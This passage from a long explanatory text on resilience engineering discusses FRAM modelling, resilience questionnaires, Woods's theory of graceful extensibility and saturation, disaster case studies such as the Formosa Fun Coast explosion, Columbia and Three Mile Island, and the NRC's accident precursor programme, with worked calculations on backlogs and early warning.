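The aspects connect the functions. Triage produces an entry on the waiting list, which is a precondition for the recheck. The nurse who returns from taking a patient to a ward is the resource for the next round. Doctors use the updated urgency level to decide whom to treat first. According to *A FRAM Glossary*, a model that records only inputs and outputs is just a flowchart, so the other four aspects distinguish the method from flowcharting.

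The procedure in *FRAM* (Hollnagel, 2017) has four main steps. The analyst identifies the functions, describes how each one varies on ordinary days and in extreme cases, examines one or more particular situations to see how the variations might combine, and proposes ways to monitor and manage the variations. *How to Build a FRAM Model* stresses that even after an accident the analyst should understand the everyday situation before explaining what went wrong.

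For the second step, the analyst asks whether each function might happen too early, too late, too much, too little, imprecisely or not at all. In the emergency department, three variations turn up:

- On busy days the triage nurse types up several patients together, so an entry and its time stamp can be fifteen minutes late.
- The nurse doing the round skips anyone whose entry is less than an hour old, because triage has only just seen them.
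- Taking a patient to a ward sometimes takes longer than planned, and the next round starts twenty minutes late.

In the third step, the analyst follows one patient. The triage nurse sees him at 13:50, but his entry doesn't appear on the list until 14:05, so the 14:00 round misses him. At 15:00 his entry is 55 minutes old, so the nurse skips him. The 16:00 round starts at 16:20, and by then nobody has checked him for two and a half hours.

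Either of the first two variations alone would have left him unchecked for 70 minutes, and the third alone for 80, but all three together left him unchecked for 150. Gordon Baxter of the University of St Andrews, in *Resilience Engineering* (2011), describes functional resonance as variability in several functions reinforcing itself and pushing one of them past its normal limits. In the example, the nurses' shortcuts were sensible ways to save time.

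The fourth step suggests a simple remedy, which is to record in each entry when the triage nurse saw the patient. This patient would then have been due for a check at 15:00, and both nurses could have kept their shortcuts. The department could also track the longest time any waiting patient has gone without a check, which is a better indicator than the number of rounds completed.

A conventional analyst might find the same problem by asking what happens if an entry is late. FRAM makes such questions routine, but the model above reveals the danger only because it includes the time stamp. Patriarca and colleagues report that analysts have traditionally relied on experience to choose functions, without a fully explicit rule for when to stop adding them. Hollnagel argues that descriptions of intractable systems are always incomplete, and this applies to FRAM models too, because they are also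 analyses made in advance.

Patriarca and colleagues found 193 relevant documents on FRAM published in English up to August 2019. Aviation was by far the most common subject, and healthcare was also common. Analysts have used FRAM on past accidents, such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and increasingly on work in progress. More than half of the documents drew on at least three sources of information, such as interviews, observation and written procedures, but about 30 per cent used only one. An assessor who receives a FRAM model should ask which sources it draws on, because a model based only on procedures describes work as imagined. Many of the studies stopped after the third step, so they found possible combinations without proposing how to manage them.

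The reviewers all had long experience with FRAM, and Hollnagel was a co-author. Their count shows that many people find the method usable, but not that its predictions are accurate.

### Checking the scores against outcomes

Researchers have also tried to measure resilience with questionnaires that suit statistical analysis. *Measuring Resilience Engineering* (2020) reviewed the quantitative studies of organisational safety published up to November 2019 and found 17, the first of them from 2013. Eleven came from Iran, and the others from Australia, Austria, Canada, Italy, Kuwait and Poland. Five studies covered petrochemical plants, four covered other process industries and two covered public hospitals. Aviation, construction, gold mining, steel, aluminium and solid waste had one study each.

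The 17 studies used 15 instruments, which measured from three to thirteen characteristics. Only one explicitly measured Hollnagel's four potentials. Most drew on themes proposed by John Wreathall, an early contributor to the field, such as management commitment, a learning culture and flexibility. No instrument covered the gap between work as imagined and work as done, although resilience engineers treat that gap as central.

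Fifteen of the studies reported some check on their instrument. A common one was Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people give consistent answers to questions meant to measure the same thing. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Several instruments reached that overall but not in every part, and in one instrument four of the ten parts fell short. For some instruments, experts also judged whether the questions covered the subject. A questionnaire can pass both checks even if everyone at a plant is overconfident in the same way.

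A more demanding check would compare scores with later safety outcomes. The review discusses one model that includes a safety outcome, by Chen, McCabe and Hyatt, which measured unsafe events through physical injuries and job stress. The review reports no comparison between an organisation's score and its accident rate, so an assessor cannot assume that an organisation scoring 4 will have fewer accidents than one scoring 3.

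A resilience score needs some outcome that could prove it wrong, even if, as Hollnagel could argue, accident counts are the wrong measure. For example, researchers could rate several hospitals before winter and then compare how long patients waited in each during the same epidemic. Without such a test, or studies that change an organisation's practices and measure the effect, a high score remains an opinion.

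The review and EUROCONTROL also disagree about comparing organisations. The review proposes a common questionnaire so that companies can benchmark themselves against one another. EUROCONTROL holds that an organisation should compare its answers only with its own earlier ones, or across its own departments. Regulators would like a common questionnaire because they have to treat companies alike. But the questions are useful only when each organisation adapts them, and companies that answered different questions cannot be ranked. A regulator who sets a pass mark on the grid is using it in a way its designers ruled out.

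### How ratings go wrong

People who rate their own organisation may not know how it performs outside their own shift. The department's 4 for responding might combine a 5 from managers with a 3 from nurses who work at night. The average alone would not show this difference, so an assessor should ask for the answers by role and shift and treat a wide gap as a finding.

Incentives also affect the answers. EUROCONTROL designed its version to help managers steer change, and respondents have little reason to overrate themselves unless a licence or a budget depends on the result. If scores rise on every question at once while equipment, staffing and procedures stay the same, respondents have probably learnt which answers people want.

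Keeping the same respondents and questions makes scores comparable, but it also lets people rehearse their answers. The assessor can get past a prepared answer by asking about a particular occasion. "When did you last change an indicator, and why?" is harder to answer by reciting a policy than "Do you revise your indicators regularly?" It also helps to question someone the organisation did not nominate, and to ask which tasks they expect to be hardest in an emergency, because a respondent who cannot think of any difficulty is probably giving a rehearsed answer.

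An organisation can satisfy some questions just by writing a document, such as EUROCONTROL's statement that the organisation "has a clearly formulated vision for the future". Hollnagel offers a better test for learning when he writes that if behaviour has not changed, probably nothing has been learned. The assessor can pick an incident report from a year ago, read its recommendations and go and see whether anyone works differently. To test responding, the assessor can ring the call-out list at night, or use a drill to test more of the plan. Anticipation is rarely a routine activity that anyone can watch, but the assessor can look for a decision about staff or equipment that managers made because of something they expected, and check that they made it before the event.

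The Australian radiation regulator, ARPANSA, has built part of this caution into its rating sheet. *Holistic Safety MicroTools* has assessors score each question low, medium or high and has space for them to record what they observed. They can also mark an item "not observed" instead of guessing. One question is how often the organisation tests its ability to respond, and assessors can check the answer against test records.

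Hollnagel intended the ratings to describe how an organisation typically works. Even an accurate rating therefore does not show how close an organisation is to saturation, the point at which it has used up its range of responses. A department correctly rated 4 under ordinary conditions may have a great deal in reserve or almost nothing.

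## Finding the point at which an organisation can no longer adapt

Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility deals with that reserve. He wanted to explain why some systems go on adapting for decades while others adapt well at first and collapse when their surroundings change. According to Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), he sets six requirements for any such theory, including that it give a unit of any size a positive way to adjust how it adapts. He therefore means the theory to guide organisations as well as to explain what happens to them.

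### Capacity for manoeuvre and saturation

Woods starts from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. He applies them to "units", which can be a nurse, a department, a hospital or a whole regional health service. A unit's capacity for manoeuvre is the part of its range of responses still available for whatever comes next. A unit is saturated when it has none left.

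Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing an organisation's remaining capacity with what current and coming demands will need. Five free beds are plenty for an emergency department on a quiet evening, but very few if the neighbouring hospital has just stopped taking ambulances. Measuring the risk therefore requires a forecast of demand as well as a count of free beds, and the forecast is harder to audit.

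Woods adds that the limits of a unit's range move, and that people easily become overconfident about where they are. One reason is that staff, like the driver at the paint factory, fill gaps that managers never see. Managers under pressure to save money may therefore cut the slack that kept the system working.

### The ten proto-theorems

Woods derives ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems, from his two assumptions. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces all ten. Statements 1 to 3 concern managing the risk of saturation, 4 to 6 concern networks of units, and 7 to 10 concern the constraints that units have to work around.

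| | In plain words | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every unit's capacity to adapt is finite, so every unit has limits | Close to a definition, since it restates that resources are finite |
| 2 | Events will go beyond those limits, so surprises keep coming, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle | Hard to refute, because it gives no rate or date |
| 3 | Every unit risks saturation, so it needs some way to extend its capacity when demand threatens to use it up | Compare how units with and without such a way perform under the same overload |
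| 4 | No unit can manage that risk alone, so units have to coordinate | Compare the largest plausible demand with what one unit could meet |
| 5 | Neighbouring units can widen or narrow one another's capacity | Observe what happens to one unit when its neighbour is overloaded |
| 6 | Units pursuing their own goals change the pressures on others, which then look for a better balance among their goals | Record how a unit's priorities shift after a neighbour changes its own |
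| 7 | Units work differently near saturation, so they need everyday ("base") capacity and a capacity to stretch ("extended"), and money spent on one is not available for the other | Compare units that divide the same budget differently |
| 8 | Every unit acts from one position in the network, and no position is best or all-knowing | Close to a definition |
| 9 | Any single viewpoint hides something, and comparing several viewpoints overcomes this | Give teams the same case with and without a second viewpoint |
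| 10 | A unit's picture of its own and others' capacity is normally wrong, so it has to keep correcting it | Ask units to predict their limits, then run a drill |

Woods's ten proto-theorems are aptly named, because most of them skip steps that a proof would need. For example, Woods concludes that events will exceed a unit's limits, but a paint factory's surroundings may change throughout its working life without ever exceeding what its staff can handle. The conclusion also requires the assumption that some changes will be large or strange enough to exceed those limits. This is often reasonable, but it depends on the system and the period, so an assessor has to establish it for each case.

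The claim about coordination has a similar gap. A network of hospitals is also a unit, so by the first statement its capacity is finite. Coordination can raise that limit but cannot remove it, and if an epidemic fills every hospital in a region at once, there may be no neighbouring hospital able to help.

In the detailed version of his tenth statement, Woods claims that units tend to underestimate demand and overestimate their everyday capacity. Imperfect knowledge explains why their estimates would be wrong, but not why they would be wrong in that direction. Woods may well be right, but only observation can show it.

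Woods's definitions of two central terms, graceful extensibility and brittleness, also depend on each other. He describes graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, and defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. Neither definition helps an assessor until someone has measured capacity for manoeuvre separately, in free beds, spare crews or hours of fuel.

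Woods presents the theory with more confidence than this warrants. Woods (2019) calls it the "first comprehensive / formal account" of how human adaptive systems succeed and fail. In a plenary lecture for the IEEE Control Systems Society, he calls it a fundamental discovery that all adaptive systems, at all scales, must be able to stretch at their limits. A claim this broad is difficult to test, because one can always conclude that a system that survived had this ability and one that collapsed lacked it. An auditor can use the ten statements to decide what to ask, but they are not evidence that a particular organisation will cope.

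### Decompensation and when to call for help

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three ways a unit loses its ability to adapt. The one most closely tied to saturation is decompensation, a sudden collapse after a period in which adaptation hid a growing disturbance.

Decompensation has two phases. In the first, a disturbance grows while people or automatic controls compensate for it, so performance stays close to normal. In the second, the compensation reaches its limit and performance drops abruptly, even if the disturbance is growing no faster than before. For example, when ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the autopilot keeps the wings level by applying more and more correction. The flight feels normal until the autopilot can correct no further, and the pilots then take over an aircraft that is already close to going out of control. Automation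 that acts faster than people can follow leaves them even less time to react.

An assessor who looks only at results will mistake the first phase for good performance. Woods calls the underlying problem the "law of fluency", which holds that people who have adapted well to their work do it so smoothly that others cannot see how hard it is.

City firefighters have learned to act during the first phase. Woods concluded from studying their critical incidents that a commander who waits until the need is definite to ask for more crews has asked too late, because the fire keeps growing while those crews travel. Commanders therefore try to avoid an "all hands" situation, in which every crew at the scene is working and nobody is free to deal with the next surprise. They hold some crews back as a tactical reserve and send for replacements once they begin to use it.

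A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. A hypothetical crew that repairs power lines can clear 10 jobs an hour. A storm arrives at hour 0, when new jobs are coming in at 6 an hour. That rate rises steadily by 2 each hour until it levels off at 14. A reserve crew from another district can clear another 6 jobs an hour but takes 3 hours to arrive.

If the manager calls the reserve crew at hour 2, when demand reaches the first crew's capacity, the reserve arrives at hour 5. Between hours 2 and 4, the excess of new jobs over completed ones rises from 0 to 4 an hour. It averages 2 an hour, so 4 jobs are waiting by hour 4. Another 4 accumulate in the next hour, and the backlog peaks at 8. The two crews together then clear 16 jobs an hour while 14 come in, so the backlog shrinks by 2 an hour and is gone at hour 9.

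If the manager calls at hour 0, the reserve arrives at hour 3. In the hour before it arrives, the excess rises from 0 to 2 jobs an hour, so 1 job is waiting. Demand is still 12 jobs an hour, and the two crews clear the waiting job by about hour 3.3. The table gives the results for calls at other times, assuming that 6 jobs an hour were coming in before the storm.

| Manager calls at | New jobs an hour at that moment | Jobs waiting at that moment | Peak backlog | Backlog cleared by |
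|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour before the storm | 6 | 0 | 0 | No backlog |
| Hour 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Hour 3.3 |
| Hour 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | Hour 6 |
| Hour 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | Hour 9 |
| Hour 3 | 12 | 1 | 12 | Hour 12 |
| Hour 4 | 14 | 4 | 16 | Hour 15 |

From hour 1 onwards, each hour of delay adds 4 jobs to the peak and 3 hours to the recovery. At hour 2 nobody is waiting for a repair, and the crew has just gone from completing 6 jobs an hour to 10, its best output of the day. The only warning is that its unused capacity has fallen from 4 jobs an hour to 0.

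The manager can use that figure at hour 0 to decide when to call for help. Unused capacity is 4 jobs an hour and demand is rising by 2 an hour each hour, so the crew will reach saturation in 2 hours, but help takes 3 hours to arrive. Whenever the crew will reach saturation before help can arrive, a backlog is already unavoidable and the manager should call at once. To avoid any backlog, the manager would have had to call an hour before the storm, based only on the forecast.

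The size of the reserve also matters. A reserve that cleared 4 jobs an hour would bring the total to 14, matching demand, so a backlog of 8 would stay at 8 until the storm ended. The same would happen with the larger reserve if the first crew, tired after five hours, had slowed from 10 jobs an hour to 8 by the time help came. In a real emergency the backlog can also slow people down, because someone has to sort it and answer waiting customers.

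Calling early also has drawbacks. If the storm fades, as some do, the reserve crew will have driven three hours for nothing and left its own district with less cover. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a backlog would do. A fire service can accept many, because wasting an hour of an engine's time is better than risking the building by arriving late. Managers who criticise staff for every unnecessary call will teach them to wait until they are certain.

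### Working at cross-purposes and sticking to outdated behaviour

Units can also fail even when each adapts sensibly to its own situation. Woods and Branlat call this working at cross-purposes. For example, two fire crews on opposite sides of a building may each hose the flames in front of them and drive the fire towards each other, or one crew may cut off another's escape route.

Stephens, Woods and colleagues, in *Colliding Dilemmas*, studied how such local strategies interact around a hospital emergency department. Suppose a nearly full intensive care unit keeps its last bed for the next emergency. The emergency department then has to look after a critically ill patient itself and assign a nurse to the bedside. The intensive care unit has protected its own capacity for manoeuvre by using up the emergency department's. Neither team has broken a rule, and an assessor who rated each department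 separately might give both a good score.

In the remaining pattern, an organisation keeps relying on behaviour that used to work even though conditions have changed. Woods's example is the loss of the shuttle Columbia, where managers under schedule pressure discounted evidence that the system was operating well outside its limits. This pattern can develop over years, and past success makes it worse because people are less likely to question a method that has long worked well.

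Woods pairs each pattern with a skill that offsets it: anticipation for decompensation, synchronisation for cross-purposes, and learning before a failure makes it necessary for outdated behaviour. An assessor who finds signs of one pattern therefore knows which skill to examine more closely.

### The hospitals after the Formosa Fun Coast explosion

On the evening of 27 June 2015, a cloud of coloured cornstarch exploded at a party in a water park in New Taipei City, Taiwan, and injured 499 people. On average, they had burns to 44 per cent of their skin. Within six hours the injured had reached 36 hospitals, with 301 people arriving by ambulance and the rest on their own. In *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the response at four of the hospitals from admission records and interviews with 34 people. The two hospitals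 under the greatest strain were about the same distance from the park.

| | Mackay Memorial Hospital, Tamsui | Taipei Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time from the park | About 20 minutes | About 22 minutes |
| Emergency department beds | 32 | 23 |
| Patients there before the burn patients came | 43 | 17 |
| First burn patient | 21:07 | 22:04 |
| Burn patients received | 60 | 30 |
| Most patients in the department at once | 88, at 23:15 | 35, at 23:30 |
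| Time above normal capacity | About 5 hours | About 3 hours |

Mackay Memorial already had 43 patients for 32 beds before the explosion, and it had no clear news of the disaster when the first seven burn patients arrived. Staff raised the alarm after treating two severe cases, then took steps that no plan or exercise had covered. Doctors set other tasks aside to put breathing tubes into 20 patients. Staff rinsed and covered lighter burns at the entrance before letting those patients into the main department, and they opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so that people could cool their own wounds. A young doctor from another department realised that burn ointment would run out and ordered an urgent delivery. Even so, the hospital took about 50 minutes from the alarm to get the situation under control.

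Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists, and its only senior plastic surgeon was absent that night. But its vice-president saw an early news report while away from the hospital, and the staff began to prepare for burn patients. The director of surgery took charge of their care and called in the surgical team early. Starting early mattered because the department passed its normal capacity at 22:20, only 16 minutes after the first burn patient arrived. As with the repair crew, most of the time available for calling help had passed before demand began to rise.

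Fifteen of the 499 injured died, a rate of 3 per cent, which Chuang and colleagues call remarkable compared with similar disasters elsewhere. The rate is limited evidence for adaptive capacity because the injured were 23 years old on average, and it reflects all their care in 36 hospitals, including weeks of burn treatment after the emergency departments had emptied. Nobody can say how many would have died if staff had kept to the plans. The contrast between the two hospitals does not isolate the effect of early warning, since Mackay Memorial received twice as many burn patients, and sooner. Woods helped to write the study, so it is not an independent check on his theory.

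The study shows that a hospital can run out of some things long before others. Mackay Memorial was short of space, stretchers, ambulances, hand-operated breathing bags and portable ventilators, and for a time it lacked people who could insert breathing tubes. Tracking a single figure, such as the number of free beds, would have missed most of these shortages.

### An early test on the railway

Moerman and colleagues assessed the theory against the case of the V250, a high-speed train for the new Fyra service between Amsterdam and Brussels. They describe this as a first attempt at such an assessment. The V250 began carrying passengers on 9 December 2012, after years of delay. The railways withdrew the whole fleet on 17 January 2013, after ice had caused one train to lose a base plate and the others had suffered repeated incidents.

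The researchers divided the ten statements into 24 smaller ones. They went through videos, reports and internal memos, some from a parliamentary inquiry, and marked 430 relevant items, 176 of which related to the theory. They then checked whether the items fitted each of the 24 statements.

They judged that 21 did. The railways added a helpdesk for drivers, platform staff and extra track capacity, but the problems grew faster than the railways could find and carry out solutions, a pattern called decompensation. The manufacturer chose designs that suited itself but caused trouble for maintenance and operations, and it did not share everything it knew about defects. The railways had bought the trains on a turnkey contract, under which the manufacturer delivers a finished product at an agreed price, which limited their chance to watch the design and testing. The railways were also overconfident.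 They started the new service in winter despite faults in the trial runs, and they cancelled the old service at the same time, so passengers could not fall back on it.

The three statements that failed to match are fairly central to the theory. The first is that each unit has a capacity for manoeuvre, which shows how much of its range it has used. The second is that risk changes with how much of that capacity remains, and the third is that everyday capacity differs from the capacity to stretch. Moerman and colleagues explain the first mismatch by noting that nobody can yet measure capacity for manoeuvre. A supporter of the theory could add that the railways failed because they did not keep track of it. But if mismatches do not count against the theory, the 21 matches are weaker evidence for it.

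Some of the matches are loose. The researchers accepted one for the statement that staying in control means managing the risk of saturation, although they noted that they had observed traditional risk management, not the idea in the theory. One researcher did all the marking, which they acknowledge could have biased the results towards confirmation. They also chose a case they already knew to be a failure and did not test a rival explanation, though an unrealistic schedule and a poor contract would account for many of the same facts.

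The study therefore shows that people can use Woods's concepts to describe a real failure, but not that the concepts would have predicted it or that a railway with more graceful extensibility would have done better. Testing that would require comparing the V250 with a train that entered service successfully under similar pressures, and checking whether its operators had kept more in reserve.

### Signs to look for before collapse

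An assessor doesn't need to accept the whole theory to look for an approaching limit. These signs follow from the cases and the calculation above, and most of them are visible on an ordinary working day:

- The organisation uses its reserve for everyday work. In routine national figures, 7.53 per cent of patients at Mackay Memorial's emergency department stayed longer than 48 hours, against 0.08 per cent at Taipei Hospital, and anyone could have compared the two before the explosion.
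- Help takes longer to arrive than the unit would take to reach saturation. The assessor needs both times, and should take the first from records of actual call-outs, because a plan gives only the intended time.
- Results stay level while the effort behind them rises. Overtime, cancelled training and managers covering shifts all show this, and none of them appears in a report on output.
- Recovery takes longer than it used to. A backlog from a busy Monday that once cleared by Tuesday now lasts until Thursday.
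- Several plans count on the same reserve. Two hospitals may both list the same agency nurses, or a whole region may depend on one fleet of ambulances, and each plan will look adequate when read alone.
- Staff have to prove that they need help before they may ask for it, or managers have reprimanded someone for asking too early.
- Managers have removed the fallback. The V250's operators did this when they ended the old train service on the day the new one began.
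- Nobody monitors the backup. Some V250 drivers could not tell that a main system had failed, because its backup had taken over and no one was checking either.
- Forecasts keep missing in the same direction. The V250's manufacturer delivered five years late, so there had been ample time to notice that the railways' estimates were too hopeful.

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. A department that runs at full capacity may be able to send patients to a neighbouring unit within minutes, and a rise in overtime may reflect a flu outbreak among the staff. It is more serious if several signs appear together or one gets steadily worse. The assessor should then ask what the unit would stop doing first if demand rose by another fifth. A manager who has thought about saturation will have an answer, and can say who has the authority to make that decision at night.

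The signs show that a limit is getting closer but not where it lies. In the detailed version of the tenth statement, Woods holds that units discover their limits only by running up against them. If so, the safest way to find a limit is to approach it on purpose, in conditions where a failure does little harm. Woods reports that some operators of large web services do this, accepting small failures in running systems to learn from them. An emergency department can do it on paper or in a drill. The organisers ask the nurse in charge to predict what will run out first, then add patients until something does. If the nurse predicts beds but the department runs out of portable ventilators, it learns what to buy and that it was wrong about its own limits.

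## Checking whether small failures will come before large ones

An emergency department can choose when a small failure happens in a drill, but most learning comes from failures that nobody chose. That learning protects people only if a failure they can survive comes before the disaster, and someone notices it and acts on it in time. Safety researchers call the earlier failure a precursor if it shares part of the accident's causal path. The long delivery at the paint factory was a precursor. If the driver told nobody about it, the factory learned nothing. If he had been away getting coffee, the first event would have been the spill.

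### How likely the warning is to come first

Suppose that accidents of one kind happen at a rate *a*, that their precursors happen at a rate *p*, and that the organisation notices each precursor with a chance *d*. Noticed precursors then arrive at the rate *pd*. If the rates stay constant, the chance that a noticed precursor comes before the first accident is its share of the two rates together:

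*pd* / (*pd* + *a*)

With ten precursors per accident and *d* = 0.3, this gives 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. With one precursor per accident, it gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 1), or 0.23.

| Precursors per accident | Notices 1 in 10 | Notices 3 in 10 | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Even an organisation that notices every precursor can have an accident first if precursors are rare. If there are ten precursors per accident, the chance that the accident comes first is 1 in 11.

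The accident can also happen during the repair. If the repair takes time *t*, the chance of getting through it safely is exp(−*at*), which multiplies the result above. For an accident that happens once in 20 years on average, a two-year repair reduces 0.75 to 0.68, and a ten-year repair reduces it to 0.45. An organisation can avoid this reduction by shutting the system down until the repair is complete, if it can afford to.

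The formula assumes that the rates are constant, that accidents and precursors happen independently of each other, and that the first noticed precursor leads to a repair that removes the cause completely. It also assumes that the organisation is equally likely to notice every precursor, however it interpreted the last one. This last assumption is probably the most dangerous. Suppose half of all organisations notice six precursors in ten and the other half never notice any, because they decided long ago that such events are harmless. The average *d* is still 0.3, but with ten precursors per accident the chance of a timely warning falls from 0.75 to 0.43.

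Nobody knows *a* before the first accident, so an assessor can rarely calculate the chance exactly. The formula is more useful for finding which of the four quantities a company has no evidence about.

### A programme that scores precursors

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme to identify precursors, which are events that might have led to a damaged reactor core. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), a review group recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors as they occurred, and the NRC set up the programme in the summer after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The plants had been reporting these events all along, but nobody had systematically picked them out.

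The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the work as now having three stages. Staff at a national laboratory check each event report against fixed criteria, such as a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system, and screen out about 85 per cent. An analyst reviews the rest and drops those that clearly carried little risk. For the remaining events, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened and calculate a score.

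The score depends on the kind of event. If something upset the plant, such as a loss of grid power, the score is the chance that this event would have led to core damage. If equipment was unavailable but wasn't needed during that time, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, although the threshold for upsets is higher at some plants. A significant precursor scores at least one in a thousand.

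A simplified, invented case shows what the first kind measures. A plant loses grid power while one of its two emergency generators is in maintenance. If the other generator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the staff have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the score is 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 in 1,000. With both generators available, and if each fails independently, the score would have been 0.25 in 1,000. The score therefore depends on how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, not on the harm done.

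Analysts count every anomaly present at the time, including planned maintenance, so an event can score highly even if nobody made a mistake. The programme resembles FRAM in this respect, since analysts using FRAM also look for ordinary conditions that become dangerous together.

The NRC's list of significant precursors has 57 entries, the latest from 2002, and 36 of them came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The highest score, 0.4, is for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. Each score estimates the chance that the event would lead to core damage, so the sum of the scores estimates how many such accidents to expect. The 36 scores add up to about 0.96, and one accident followed. The match is partly luck, since two events supply 0.7 of the total and the early models were crude. Still, the same sum done in early 1979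 would have given reason to worry about the industry's record.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and identified nine as precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding at a plant that had filed no report. The ten years to 2024 produced 74 precursors, the fewest of any ten-year period in the programme, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

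The programme meets the condition on noticing better than most organisations could. Sattison calls compliance with the reporting rules "virtually absolute", because the law requires the reports, penalties are severe and inspectors work at every plant. The programme has done less well on speed. The report on the events of 1984 appeared in May 1987, and analysts did not finish analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. Sattison gives an estimate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979. At that rate, a fleet of 70 reactors would have one about every six years, and if a repair took two years to reach every plant, the chance of an accident in the meantime would be more than 1 in 4.

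A more important limit for surprises is that analysts can score an event only if the model contains the accident it might have led to. In 1990 they found 28 precursors, plus 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyse or lacked the information to analyse. Sattison rightly concludes that a noteworthy event with no place in the models suggests that the models may be inadequate. Learning from precursors therefore depends on hazard analysis, and the events that do not fit are the most likely to point to something the analysis has missed.

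### How foam strikes became normal

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier launches, so NASA had precursors. EUROCONTROL's *Patterns in How People Think and Work* describes Columbia as a case where NASA had abundant warning signals but discounted them.

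Woods describes schedule pressure and trust in past success. The white paper, which draws on the accident board's findings, adds that people worked on the problem in separate groups, so nobody saw all of it. Debris strikes also fell well outside what NASA had analysed. Without an analysis to tell harmless strikes from dangerous ones, NASA had to rely on safe landings as evidence, and the strikes became more familiar each time.

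Safe landings are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each foam strike had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle, twenty strikes in a row would still end in twenty safe landings more than a third of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Managers who had concluded from the first ten landings that foam was harmless would have become more confident after the next ten. Their chance of taking a strike seriously was falling while the strikes continued, so the assumption of a constant *d* fails.

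### Weak signals and ordinary work

Foam strikes were at least visible. Weak signals are harder to use because they are ambiguous early signs of trouble that established measures do not count. EUROCONTROL has run two projects on such signals in air traffic management, the first in 2014. The 2014 project concluded that organisations should attend to disconnected pieces of information, differences between work as imagined and work as done, recurring patterns, and tests of the system's resilience. The white paper comes from the second project and covers the recurring patterns.

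One pattern is the workaround, the adjustment people make when a procedure does not fit the situation. Woods's law of fluency applies here too. Skilled adaptation hides the difficulty it overcomes, so workarounds hide the gap between the procedure and the situation, which EUROCONTROL compares to a crevasse under snow. EUROCONTROL recommends recording where and when workarounds occur. If the records show controllers working around a new tool in one sector on busy mornings, managers learn where the tool does not fit before any aircraft come too close together.

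Another pattern is automation surprise. The researcher Earl Wiener observed crews in the new computerised cockpits of the 1980s and heard pilots ask each other what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. Such questions are easy to collect, and they show that crews have lost track of the automation well before an accident happens. But according to the white paper, aviation has tended to ignore these findings, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a later aircraft whose automation surprised pilots with fatal results.

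EUROCONTROL also describes four ways people react to overload. They can drop tasks, do every task less thoroughly, move work to a quieter time or bring in more people. The last two require foresight, so a team that used to rely on them and now mostly drops tasks may be running out of spare capacity. An assessor can look for that shift in rosters and logs.

Resilience engineers propose to study ordinary successful work in this way, and they want to raise *p* in the formula. Accidents and near misses are rare, but workarounds happen every day. The emergency department in the FRAM example could have found the danger in its waiting-room checks by studying any busy afternoon, before a patient was harmed. Leveson disputes that successes can teach this much.

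Ordinary work produces many events, but most lead nowhere, and someone has to recognise the few that matter. EUROCONTROL gives no figures for how many weak signals turned out to be false alarms. It regards experiments and standard reliability statistics as ill-suited to this kind of work, which leaves no obvious way to find out. Its examples show that the patterns recur across industries, but not that watching for them prevents accidents.

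### Whether signals are clear only in hindsight

The EUROCONTROL paper opens with a remark by Woods and the physician Richard Cook that "the future seems implausible, the past incredible". After an accident, investigators regularly find that all the information was available but nobody had connected it. A sceptic will answer that investigators know which pieces to connect only because they know the outcome.

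In the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. A relief valve had also stuck open on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The NRC's list of significant precursors gives that event a score of 1 in 1,000, the lowest that qualifies. Of the 36 significant precursors before the accident, 29 have higher scores. Analysts who had ranked them by score in early 1979 would have had no reason to start with Davis-Besse, the event that most resembled the accident.

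The sceptic is right that the decisive warning did not stand out, but people could have seen the danger without hindsight. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned 13 months before the accident that operators needed more precise instructions, and nobody followed up. By then, relief valves had repeatedly stuck open at the company's plants (nine times in all before the accident), and the company had not told its customers. Anyone who grouped the events by type would have noticed the repetition without guessing which plant would be next.

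The best protection against hindsight is to set the criteria beforehand and apply them to every report, as the NRC does, whether or not an accident follows. An organisation can do the same with weak signals by writing down which signal will trigger which action and, after a year, counting how many signals were followed by a real problem. Many will be false alarms, which managers have to tolerate, just as they do when crews call for help early.

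### Whether small and large accidents share causes

In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still use. He claimed that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many managers concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing minor accidents. Critics object that nobody can now check the records behind the ratio and that minor injuries often have different causes from disasters.

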